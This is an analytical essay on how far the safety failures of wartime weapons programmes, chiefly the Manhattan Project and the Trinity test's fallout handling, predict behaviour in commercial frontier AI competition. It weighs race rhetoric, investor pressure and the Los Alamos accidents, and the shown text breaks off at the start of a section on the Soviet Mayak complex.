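# Wartime weapons programmes and commercial AI competition: how far the comparison holds

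## The comparison and the differences its critics have listed

During the Second World War several governments ran crash programmes, which spent huge amounts of money and labour to get a new weapon before the enemy did. The best known is the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. It began with a letter that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, asking the government to look into the military uses of uranium fission. A small committee made little headway until encouraging British calculations led officials to enlarge the work and hand it to the Army Corps of Engineers in 1942. By 1945 the United States had two working types of bomb, and it dropped one of each on Japanese cities. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, puts the final cost at $2 billion, five times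 the first estimate. At its peak the project employed nearly one in every thousand Americans, most of whom did not know what they were making. About 80 percent of the money went to the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge that produced the explosive material, while 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the project's main scientific laboratory.

Wartime weapons programmes repeatedly gave up safety for speed, and many people expect the same of frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models. These companies use data centres to train general-purpose models on vast amounts of text and other data. The models can write, program and carry out tasks. Each company sells access to its model and starts on the next one. Because private firms lead this work, *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats commercial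 incentives as a likely influence on how the technology develops.

American officials have compared the two kinds of project. The first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The recommendation's specific steps are multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top-priority rating under defence procurement rules for the goods those companies need. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project had to work through contracts with AI companies.

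On 28 February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge and called for a "Manhattan Project 2" in AI (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*). Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was at the news conference. In a written statement, Wright said the country was at the start of a new Manhattan Project (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, 2025). Others make the comparison out of alarm. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds that today's AI developers give the same reasons for their work as the bomb-builders did.

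Wellerstein found that calls for a "new Manhattan Project" became common only after the Soviet Union fell, and that people have since wanted one for cancer, solar power and nutritional supplements. Most of these people want the original project's speed and success. Using its history to form expectations about safety requires a stricter standard of comparison than a shared sense of urgency.

### When history supports a prediction

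A wartime pattern, a recurring way in which a weapons programme gave up safety for speed, transfers to AI only when what caused it in wartime is also present in AI competition. Suppose, for example, that wartime programmes skipped safety tests. That history is a reason to expect skipped tests at AI companies only if the same cause is at work there. Without that cause, the companies may still skip tests for reasons of their own, but the evidence for that has to come from the companies.

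By the same standard, a difference between the two cases counts against the comparison only if it affects the cause they are said to share. A bomb is metal and a model is software, which matters a great deal to an inspector who has to count them but hardly at all to a manager deciding whether to cut a week of testing.

Secrecy, for example, narrowed review of the atomic bomb project. Vannevar Bush, who ran much of American wartime research, told Roosevelt that defending the bomb's budget before a congressional committee would ruin the secret. So Roosevelt paid for the early work out of discretionary funds, and officials sent away congressmen who tried to audit it. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in how the country would use the weapon. It was May 1945 before the Secretary of War appointed a committee to consider what would come after the war. In his essay for the Federation of American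 Scientists, Wellerstein blames haste and secrecy for how little thought anyone gave to the long-term consequences.

Part of this applies to AI companies, which guard their methods as trade secrets. Outsiders cannot examine a model that a company keeps to itself, so few people can object before a release. But companies have no wartime security force to silence critics, and anyone with an account can probe a model once it is on sale, so the comparison is much weaker after release. The example also shows a problem with the method, because haste and secrecy occurred together in the 1940s and their effects are hard to separate.

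Five disanalogies might break the link between wartime causes and AI:

1. Private firms decide how fast to build AI and what to test, whereas governments made those decisions for wartime weapons.
2. No government has declared war over AI, so the emergency powers and the obedience that war brings are mostly absent.
3. AI companies work under investor pressure, because shareholders, lenders and would-be funders expect growth or returns, while wartime programmes worked under survival pressure, the expectation that losing would mean death, conquest or national destruction.
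4. The worst harms from AI could be global, which would make them a shared hazard (a danger that one competitor creates and everyone bears), whereas an accident at a wartime plant mainly threatened the people in and around it.
5. AI companies rely on iteration, releasing a version, learning from its failures and releasing a corrected one every few months, whereas the Manhattan Project set off a single test device before it bombed Hiroshima.

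These differences do not all have the same effect. Iteration might make a skipped test less harmful, because the company can fix the problem within weeks, but a shared hazard makes skipping more tempting, because the company that saves the time bears only a small part of the damage.

### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

AI researchers have drawn on nuclear history for years, mostly to design policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and maps what they took from that history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then followed up the reference lists. The review included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain.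 It excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing agreements to particular AI applications.

The works fall into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed post-war plans for international control. The second is security strategy between rival states, including deterrence. The third is international institutions, where the work mostly concerns whether an international body could inspect AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material. The fourth and newest is domestic safety regulation, where authors look to the rules for nuclear power plants.

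Writers who compare AI competition with wartime weapons programmes acknowledge that software is harder to inspect than uranium, that AI develops faster, that private industry dominates it, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. They also tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy.

Hatz's central finding is that an analogy can be useful despite these differences. Nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry. It also contains failures to learn from, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. And it makes radical proposals respectable, because serious people once proposed handing the bomb to an international authority. Even the differences can be instructive, since working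 out why nuclear-style inspection would fail on software teaches us something about software.

All of this is reasonable, but it settles less than it might seem to. Hatz selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so the review was unlikely to include scholars who considered the analogy and dropped it. An analogy can also be useful without being predictive. A strategist can borrow the idea of deterrence without claiming that AI companies will behave like weapons programmes. None of the four areas covers how wartime urgency affected the safety of the work itself. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study of early nuclear diplomacy is in the review, also caution that the history happened only once, so there is no second case to check it against. This caution applies to any forecast of this kind.

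### A list from 2019, checked against 2026

In 2019 the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina drew up the best-known list of differences in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded because of a peculiar set of circumstances, none of which properly applied to AI. One of their five differences has since reversed completely, and some of the others have held up better than the rest.

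The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, which Martin and Halina put at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. They thought that only a wealthy state could commit so much to one technical project, and probably only in wartime. They noted that Congress had cancelled a giant particle accelerator in 1993 when its cost reached $12 billion. But they allowed that the whole world might spend as much on AI over several decades as the Manhattan Project cost.

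Four companies together now spend far more every quarter than the Manhattan Project cost. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their capital spending plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, the upper end of which is nearly 25 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. In the third quarter alone, the four companies spent over $210 billion, or seven times the project's cost.

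That ratio overstates the gap. Prices have risen since 2019, so the bomb's cost is closer to $40 billion today. The companies' budgets also pay for ordinary cloud computing and, at Amazon, for warehouses. The American economy is also much larger than it was in 1945. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of national output in its most expensive year, while $740 billion is a little over 2 percent. Even with these corrections, the claim made in 2019 does not hold. Meta's planned spending for a single year, the smallest of the four, is more than three times the bomb's total cost.

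The two cases now differ in who supplies the money and what they want back, rather than in how much is spent. Roosevelt's funds never had to earn a return. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that investors are now watching for the companies' spending to begin to pay, and puts that spending at nearly three times its level two years earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the total for five companies at as much as $828 billion and links it to a sharp fall in technology shares.

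Fear is the most complicated difference on the list. The bomb's builders believed they were racing Hitler, and Martin and Halina wrote that worries about AI did not reach that scale. Some people in the field are now that worried. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reproduces the resignation notice of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered that Coxon was right about how seriously AI researchers take the danger, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

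This fear is as great as anything the physicists felt. But they feared that an enemy would get the weapon first, which is a reason to hurry, while Coxon and Hubinger fear the technology itself. That looks like a reason to slow down, although someone who expects a careless rival to build it anyway might hurry out of the same fear. Fear of an enemy is easier to find in Washington. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026), quotes Vice President Vance on the prospect of Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-mediated AI, and Defense Secretary Hegseth, who ranked the risk of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals do not quite match human ones. Officials do speak of something like survival pressure, but that does not show that it drives a company's decision about when to release a model.

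The remaining three differences mostly hold. By 1942 the bomb's designers could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) likewise argues that the project's real lesson is the importance of talent and steady research funding. AI still has no comparable theory of intelligence. Martin and Halina concluded that crash spending without settled principles would be a risky bet, but later events have counted against that conclusion. Developers found that models became more capable in a fairly regular way as they grew and trained on more data, and could use this pattern without being able to explain it. The missing theory is still a problem for safety. Physicists could calculate much of what a device would do before they set it off, while AI developers often discover what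 a model can do by training and testing it.

The bomb was also a well-defined goal, and the Trinity test in July 1945 showed that it worked. Researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's definition includes surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which no single test could confirm.

Finally, AI expertise is still scattered. During the war, refugee physicists from Central Europe and young American scientists worked on one goal under military control. AI researchers work for competing businesses and move between them; Coxon had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Martin and Halina thought the electrical grid a better comparison for AI than the bomb, because it began in the private sector, grew piecemeal, and came under regulation before it could work at large scale. The grid comparison fits the ownership of AI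 well, but it fits the sums of money involved and the fears about AI in 2026 rather less well.

### Whether the race has an end

Arbel and Tokson begin their own criticism of the race metaphor with the lack of a moment of success. Unlike the space race, which ended with a flag on the Moon, military AI has no endpoint, only dangerous capabilities that accumulate on both sides. To win for good, a country would have to use a temporary lead to disable its rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson argue that if politicians mean this by winning, they should say so in public.

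Knowledge also leaks between AI companies, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and kept quiet about its methods. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1. Companies also copy one another by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies that involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

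Nuclear secrets leaked too. Soviet spies got deep into the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Trinity. The comparable interval for o1 was four months, though the two cases otherwise look rather alike. Not all knowledge leaks quickly, however. Arbel and Tokson grant that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest computer chips have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on know-how that nobody can pick up from a published paper.

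The most serious objection to Arbel and Tokson's argument concerns self-improving AI. If a system could do the work of AI researchers, a company with a small lead would have slightly better researchers, which would build a better system and widen the lead. The race would then have something close to a finish line. Arbel and Tokson reply that a durable lead requires exponential growth, but diminishing returns are the norm in technology, and that chips, factories and electricity will probably set the final limits.

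How much a lead matters depends on how capability grows. Let the leader's capability after *t* months of self-improvement be *C*(*t*), and let a rival follow the same path *d* months behind. If *C*(*t*) = e^(*gt*), the leader stays ahead by the constant factor e^(*gd*), and the absolute gap keeps widening. If capability doubles every two months, for example, a leader four months ahead stays four times as capable as its rival for as long as the growth lasts. If instead *C*(*t*) = ln *t*, the gap is ln(*t*/(*t* − *d*)), which shrinks towards zero. A four-month lead then gives a gap of 0.41 after one year and 0.07 after five.

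The reply therefore works under diminishing returns but not under exponential growth, as its authors accept. Even with diminishing returns, the gap is wide at the start, and a country or company intent on doing something irreversible would need that gap only temporarily.

However, people's beliefs about the shape of the curve may predict their behaviour better than its true shape does. Fear of a German bomb launched the Manhattan Project, although Germany never had a serious programme to produce one. Coxon described OpenAI and Anthropic as racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. People who believe in such a prize will hurry whether or not it exists. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that talk of a race can bring one about, and the Bennett School of Public Policy's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) contains the same warning. In it, the war-studies scholar Lawrence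 Freedman shows that domestic pressures can lock states into such contests as firmly as real geopolitical need can.

Arbel and Tokson worry most about safety. They write that race talk either puts real pressure on developers or gives a convenient excuse to those who neglect safety. Both would look the same from outside, with shortened tests and speeches about China. The wartime pattern applies to AI only if the pressure is real. If the talk is an excuse, the neglect has another cause, most likely the market, and studies of other hurried industries would be a better guide than the history of the bomb.

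### Who decides, and what counts as safe

Martin and Halina conceded one strong similarity, which is that inventors have little control over how others use their technology. In the Franck Report of 1945, physicists in Chicago urged the United States not to use the bomb as a weapon of war and foresaw an arms race, but the government used it anyway. In AI, the inventors are closer to the people who make the decisions, because the head of a company can order a release.

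Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds this concentration of power the most useful part of the nuclear comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Individual heads of frontier AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, could also make decisions that eventually harm millions of people. That harm would be less direct, because it would come from other people misusing a released model, for instance to design a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. Gibbons points out that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first, that most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with that power, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

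This is persuasive as a warning about power but weaker as a prediction about haste, because the two kinds of concentration have different origins. The usual defence of sole authority is that a president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. A company deciding on a release date faces no such emergency. Its chief executive has that power through ownership and corporate rules, and can take another month if the board, the investors and the competition allow it. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, secrecy limited decisions to a handful of people, and the president at the top answered to voters, which no chief executive does.

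Gibbons argues that writers have also paid too little attention to safety in the comparison, and that the US government needs room and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Safety involves different problems in the two fields. A warhead is safe if it does not go off by accident or in the wrong hands, and its designers know exactly which event they want to prevent. An AI model can do harm while working as its makers intended, such as when a user asks for help with a cyberattack, or by pursuing goals that nobody meant to give it. Arbel and Tokson compare deploying a superintelligent system before anyone can align it to stockpiling nuclear weapons before there are protocols against accidental detonation.

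Some of the works Hatz reviewed propose adopting a rule from modern nuclear power regulation called affirmative safety, which requires a developer to demonstrate that certain risks stay below a threshold fixed in advance. Others explain that this is harder for AI because its inner workings are opaque and its safety goals can be ambiguous. The Manhattan Project had no outside regulator, so people who hold up nuclear safety as a model for AI are referring to an industry that took shape decades later, under peacetime law.

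## Archives: what wartime urgency did to safety, and what caused it

Because nobody outside the Manhattan Project regulated it, its own officers and scientists decided how much danger was acceptable, and many of their memos and field notes survive. Five wartime patterns recur in these records and in the histories based on them, each with a likely cause:

1. The schedule outruns safety work, because a date with political or military weight behind it is harder to move than a safety plan.
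2. Urgency outlives the threat that justified it, because new reasons to hurry turn up before anyone has to defend carrying on.
3. Nobody tells or asks the people whom the work endangers, because officials want to keep a secret and, for longer, to avoid lawsuits.
4. Secrecy narrows review, because people who do not know about a danger cannot object to it, and managers steer around those who could.
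5. Safety staff advise but cannot stop the work, because the chain of command leaves the decision to whoever has to finish the job.

The Trinity test of 16 July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, brought most of these together within a few weeks.

### How Trinity got its date

Trinity tested a plutonium bomb that worked by implosion, in which explosives on all sides squeeze the metal until a runaway chain reaction starts. The leaders of Los Alamos trusted their simpler uranium bomb without a full test, but they thought the implosion bomb was too complicated to use without one. A dud over enemy territory would also have given the enemy the plutonium. The fullest account of what the test did to its surroundings is *The Trinity Test*, a chapter from a study of the Los Alamos archives done for the CDC, the American public health agency.

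The planners first aimed to hold the test on 4 July, then on 13 July. On 30 June each division leader submitted the earliest date they could be ready, and the committee in charge of the implosion work moved the test to 16 July. In *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test*, Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who directed the test, attributes the change to readiness.

Diplomacy also put pressure on the test date. President Truman was due to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam in Germany, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he delayed the conference until mid-July in the hope of a successful test by then. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, asked for a test on 14 July so that the result would be known in time. The test team held out for 17 July. On 7 July J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Groves that the test could take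 place on the 16th but no earlier, because some parts of the bomb would not be ready.

The test took place on 16 July, between the two periods that Jack Hubbard, the chief meteorologist, had picked for their weather. His first choice was 18 to 21 July and his second was 12 to 14 July. According to *The Atomic Bomb Detonates* (2022), the planners passed over better weather on 18 and 19 July because the president needed the result as soon as possible. The CDC study gives more weight to missing parts. Both accounts can be right, since the missing parts ruled out the earlier period and the Potsdam conference was a reason not to wait for the later one.

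Hubbard expected thunderstorms on the 16th but agreed to the date anyway. The storms came, and Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the test for an hour and a half until the rain stopped. The planners were willing to delay the test by hours for bad weather, but they did not wait for the dates Hubbard considered better, which were only two days away.

### The warnings and the evacuation plan

The main danger to outsiders was fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion lifts into the air and drops downwind. According to the laboratory history *Los Alamos*, Groves later recalled that the Los Alamos scientist Joseph Hirschfelder had raised it as a real problem only six months before the test. On 7 May the planners rehearsed the test with 108 tons of ordinary explosives threaded with tubes of dissolved reactor fuel. Smaller shots had led them to expect about 10 percent of the radioactivity to stay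 in the soil nearby. Only 2 percent did, and most of the rest went up with the cloud.

In June, Hirschfelder and his colleague John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force an evacuation. They estimated that a person there could receive about 22 roentgens in the hours after the explosion. The roentgen measures radiation exposure. The daily limit for Los Alamos staff was 0.1, and a sudden dose of around 400 kills about half of people who are not treated. They suggested holding down the dust with crushed rock, concrete slurry and a film of oil. Hirschfelder remembered that very few people believed them. Their memo is among the declassified papers that the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute in Washington, has published with commentary.

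Captain James Nolan, the deputy head of the medical group, carried a safety plan to Groves at Oak Ridge. By Nolan's account, Groves read it and asked whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", after the newspaper chain known for lurid stories. Nolan needed the help of Colonel Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, to get the plan approved. Nolan told this story to a journalist years later and may have embellished it, but it fits other evidence of Groves's priorities. When Groves visited Los Alamos in April for a briefing on the test, his first questions were about legal matters, and he dismissed the idea of warning ranchers and townspeople in advance.

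Once Groves had approved the plan, the Army put real effort into it. Intelligence agents tried to find and map everyone living within 40 miles. A detachment of about 150 soldiers waited with trucks, tents and enough food for 450 people for two days. Monitoring teams had radios and radiation meters, and other agents sat in towns up to 100 miles away with recording instruments. The Army also wanted their records as protection against claims for damages. Dr Louis Hempelmann, the head of the medical group, recalled "feverish activity" to make the monitoring work whichever way the wind blew.

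Two days before the test, Warren and Hempelmann also set the dose that would justify evacuating people at 75 roentgens over two weeks. The staff limit of 0.1 roentgens a day adds up to 1.4 over the same period, so a rancher who had never heard of the bomb could receive more than 50 times a laboratory worker's limit before the Army would evacuate him. This was partly due to ignorance, since doctors in 1945 thought mainly about burns and radiation sickness, and hardly at all about cancers decades later. But Warren and Hempelmann knew the staff limit well, and they set the public limit at a level that would make an evacuation very unlikely.

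The laboratory also loosened the limit for the Trinity test crew. It replaced the daily limit of 0.1 roentgens with advice that no one should willingly receive more than 5 roentgens at one exposure, because it put getting the measurements ahead of keeping to its ordinary rules.

The medical group could not overrule any of this. According to Hempelmann's *Health and Monitoring Organization and Preparations*, it was to advise, and to avoid giving direct orders except in an emergency. Permission for hazardous activities came from Bainbridge, the test director. Hempelmann's health group had 35 people, and he reported to Bainbridge, according to *Radiation Safety at the Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*. Bainbridge was therefore responsible both for carrying out the test and for approving its hazardous activities. The war may have made that arrangement easier to accept, but any organisation with a hierarchy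 can produce it.

### What the monitors measured

The bomb went off at about 5:29 in the morning with the force of some 21,000 tons of TNT. The laboratory's theorists had predicted between 5,000 and 10,000. For the first half hour the monitors thought the cloud was heading northwest, where most of the soldiers were waiting, but its main fallout came down to the northeast. At 8:30 a team there measured about 20 roentgens an hour in a gorge the monitors came to call Hot Canyon. At 8:49 the readings were 3.3 in the hamlet of Bingham and 6.5 at a point four miles east. The chief monitor sent a courier to tell the base camp that projected doses had reached 90 percent of the limit.

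Such a projection can be made with the standard rule that radiation from fallout weakens roughly in proportion to *t*^(−1.2), where *t* is the time since the explosion. The rate therefore falls about tenfold when *t* grows sevenfold. A person who stays in one place from time *t*₁, when the hourly rate is *R*₁, until time *t*₂ receives a total of 5*R*₁*t*₁[1 − (*t*₁/*t*₂)^0.2]. With a rate of 6.5 roentgens an hour at 3.3 hours and a stay of two weeks, the total is about 65 roentgens, or 87 percent of the 75-roentgen limit. By the same rule, the rate should have fallen to 4.2 roentgens an hour by 10:18 that morning. The monitors measured 1.6 roentgens an hour, because the dust was still dispersing and settling, and nobody ordered an evacuation.

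The Army released its evacuation detachment at 1 p.m., before a counter in the town of Carrizozo ran off its scale later that afternoon. Officials discussed moving the residents, took more readings and decided against it. The level there turned out to be low, about 1.5 thousandths of a roentgen an hour. Other monitors had followed the cloud out of radio range and were still finding fallout as far as 112 miles to the north while officials at the base camp were telling Washington that the danger was passing.

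The worst failure came to light the next day, when Hempelmann and a colleague drove out to investigate puzzling readings from Hot Canyon. About a mile from the highest measurement, they found an adobe house, hidden from the road, where an elderly couple named Ratliff lived with a young grandson. The Army's survey had missed them and a second ranch nearby. Los Alamos later estimated the Ratliffs' external dose over two weeks at 47 roentgens, about 33 times the staff limit but only 63 percent of the level for evacuation, so they might not have been evacuated even if the survey had found them.

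That estimate also left out whatever they swallowed or breathed in. The family drank rainwater that ran off their tin roof into a cistern, and it rained the night after the test.

Warren reported to Groves on 21 July that no house his teams had investigated received a dangerous amount of fallout. The Department of Energy's *Safety and the Trinity Test* recounts that he also called the fallout potentially a very dangerous hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He wanted any future test to have at least 150 miles of empty land around it, compared with about 15 at Trinity. A day later he wrote more freely to Nolan: "Boy what a narrow escape." He thought many people would have died if the wind had been steady, as the planners had intended.

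This letter makes it harder to blame the near miss on the test's date. The unsettled weather seems to have helped by spreading the dust more thinly. After a delay of two or three days, the wind might have carried the cloud clear of every house, or a steady wind might have dropped all the dust on a few houses. The effects of haste are clearer in the preparations, which began in earnest about a month before the test. With more time, the Army might have found the Ratliffs, and the monitors might have had radios that reached the base camp.

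### What the neighbours were told

People saw the flash across New Mexico, and windows broke 120 miles away. The Army announced that an ammunition magazine had exploded with no loss of life, and that gas shells in the magazine might make it desirable to move a few civilians from their homes temporarily. Groves had stationed an officer in the Associated Press office in Albuquerque to suppress alarming stories.

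That last detail gave the Army an excuse to evacuate people without revealing the bomb, so secrecy alone cannot explain why the Army moved nobody. The CDC study concludes that the desire for secrecy and to avoid legal claims together led to decisions that officials would probably not have made at later tests.

Events after Hiroshima help to separate the two motives. Once the government had announced the bomb and described the test, it had much less reason to hide the fallout from the people living in it. But doctors and intelligence agents visited the Ratliffs at least seven times over two years under various pretexts, looked them over, and never told them why they had come. There is no record of steps to reduce the family's exposure. Hempelmann said in 1986 that a few people were probably overexposed but that neither side could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

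The Army dealt more openly with the cattle, because their injuries were visible. As many as 600 had signs of radiation damage, including burns and patchy hair loss, and the Army bought 75 of them from ranchers.

Nobody knows how much harm the fallout did to people. The monitors never checked residents for radioactive material inside their bodies, and the CDC researchers declined to estimate the damage. The National Cancer Institute later used models and estimated that the test caused 9.7 percent of thyroid cancers and 0.3 percent of all cancers among New Mexico's 1945 population, according to the National Security Archive. In 1990 Congress set up compensation for people living downwind of nuclear tests, but it did not include New Mexico until 2025.

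The fear of lawsuits is the cause most likely to matter outside wartime, since any organisation that can be sued has a reason not to look too closely at harm it may have done. The war also gave the Army the power to plant a false story and keep the true one out of the newspapers.

The wish to avoid other people's authority had even shaped the choice of site. Groves preferred a place in California until he learned that he would need permission from General George Patton, whom he disliked. He also wanted no Native Americans living on the land, because he would then have had to deal with the Secretary of the Interior. Patton and the Secretary could have asked awkward questions, though neither was a radiation expert and they might not have made the test safer. After a single test, the project's own chief doctor judged the chosen site too small.

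### Germany drops out of the race

Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, but by late 1944 the Americans had good evidence that there was none. An intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies through Europe to investigate German atomic research. Its members looked for factories on the scale of Hanford and Oak Ridge and found no sign of them. In late November they found papers at the University of Strasbourg which strongly suggested that the German programme had never got beyond research, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one within a reasonable time.

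Some doubt was still sensible, because it is hard to prove that a secret project does not exist, and Germany had surprised the Allies with jet fighters and ballistic missiles. The last fears ended only in April 1945, the month before Germany surrendered, when the mission captured most of Germany's uranium.

Work at Los Alamos sped up after Germany surrendered. At the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 hearings on his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that the tempo did change, "but it was upward", and that he could not think of a time when the laboratory had worked harder to speed things up than between the surrender and the use of the bomb (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He had also suggested design changes that would have used the nuclear material more efficiently, but Groves refused because any delay was unacceptable.

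Oppenheimer said this when his loyalty was under investigation, so he had strong reason to present himself as devoted to the war effort. The design changes were also about efficiency, so refusing them did not mean cutting corners on safety. Still, the Trinity schedule supports his account.

The war with Japan is the simplest explanation. Oppenheimer testified that his colleagues wanted the bomb finished before the war ended, so that it would be available if needed, and that they had been told an invasion of Japan was inevitable. This urgency differed from the original kind. The Allies suspected, correctly, that Japan's atomic research had not got far, and by the summer of 1945 the United States was in no danger of conquest. The urgency now came from the prospect of many more deaths before victory. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Alex Wellerstein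 on how a project to build a deterrent against Germany gradually became one to build a weapon for use against Japan, with no single day on which everyone had to decide whether to go on.

The war with Japan explains the pace of the work better than it explains the date of the Trinity test. The invasion of Japan was planned for November, and the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima did not depend on the test. Delaying the test by two days in July might have set back the plutonium bomb a little. That would have done real harm if it prolonged a war that was killing thousands of people a day, but nobody could know that it would.

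The Soviet Union explains the date more easily. Stalin had promised to join the war against Japan, and the Department of Energy's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb* notes that Truman needed that help much less once he knew the bomb worked. A result on 16 July was useful at the Potsdam conference, whereas one in August would have come too late. This explanation overlaps with the first, because how to end the war with Japan was also at stake at Potsdam. It also explains little about the months before the conference was arranged.

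The project had also spent its money with hardly any scrutiny from Congress. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilisation office, warned Roosevelt to expect a relentless investigation if the project failed. An official worried about that would want a working bomb before peace made the spending look pointless. An official who only wanted to save soldiers' lives would also want the bomb quickly and would have behaved in much the same way, so it is hard for historians to tell the two motives apart from what officials did.

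Finally, large projects have momentum. The planners had ordered a 214-ton steel vessel called Jumbo to save the plutonium if the test failed. They gave up the idea by March 1945, because Hanford would soon supply enough plutonium for a second try. The vessel still went to New Mexico in April, where a 64-wheel trailer hauled it 25 miles across the desert and it stood unused near the tower. Oppenheimer saw momentum in the scientists too. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he told the hearing, and he thought this had been true of the atomic bomb. A rare exception was the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos once he learned that Germany had no bomb.

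The most likely explanation is that the war with Japan kept the pace up, the Potsdam conference set the week of the Trinity test, and the money already spent and the project's momentum made it easy not to reconsider. The records do not show how much each contributed, but they are evidence against the idea that urgency rises and falls with the threat that first justified it. If the same holds for AI, evidence that a feared rival is far behind will slow developers only if they have no other reason to hurry.

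### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Japan announced its surrender on 14 August 1945, Washington time. On the night of 21 August, Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, went back to his laboratory at Los Alamos to continue an experiment. He was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a ball of plutonium. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the metal, and enough bricks would make the ball critical, meaning that its chain reaction would sustain itself. The rules forbade him to work without a colleague, but only a guard was in the room with him. He dropped the last brick onto the pile, saw a blue glow, and pulled the assembly apart by hand. He died 25 days later.

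The laboratory tightened its rules but went on doing such experiments by hand. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same ball of plutonium, this time between two half-shells of beryllium. He had taken out the spacers that should have stopped the shells from closing and was holding the upper shell open with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, the shells closed, and there was another blue flash. Slotin knocked the upper shell away, which probably saved the other seven people in the room. He died nine days later. Los Alamos then began doing these experiments by remote control.

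No enemy was forcing the pace when either accident happened, but the war still had something to do with the deaths. Both men had learned their trade in a wartime laboratory where working by hand was quicker than building remote equipment, and they kept working that way after the emergency that had excused it was over. Daghlian's accident came so soon after the surrender that it hardly counts as a peacetime case. Slotin's is better evidence, because the laboratory had had nine months since Daghlian's fatal accident to change its methods. Its next big task was a pair of atomic tests in the Pacific that summer, which put it under a deadline but not under threat from an enemy.

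The accidents also differ from Trinity in who took the shortcut. Slotin himself chose to use a screwdriver, without orders from a general. He was an expert who had done the experiment many times, and his confidence is enough to explain the choice. People cut corners this way in many kinds of workplaces, whether or not they are in a race.

### Mayak, a crash programme in peacetime

The Soviet Union began its all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, after it had won its war with Germany. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, was in charge. Prisoners did much of the construction. The programme's plutonium came from Mayak, a closed complex in the southern Urals whose first reactor started up in June 1948, a little over a year before the first Soviet bomb test.

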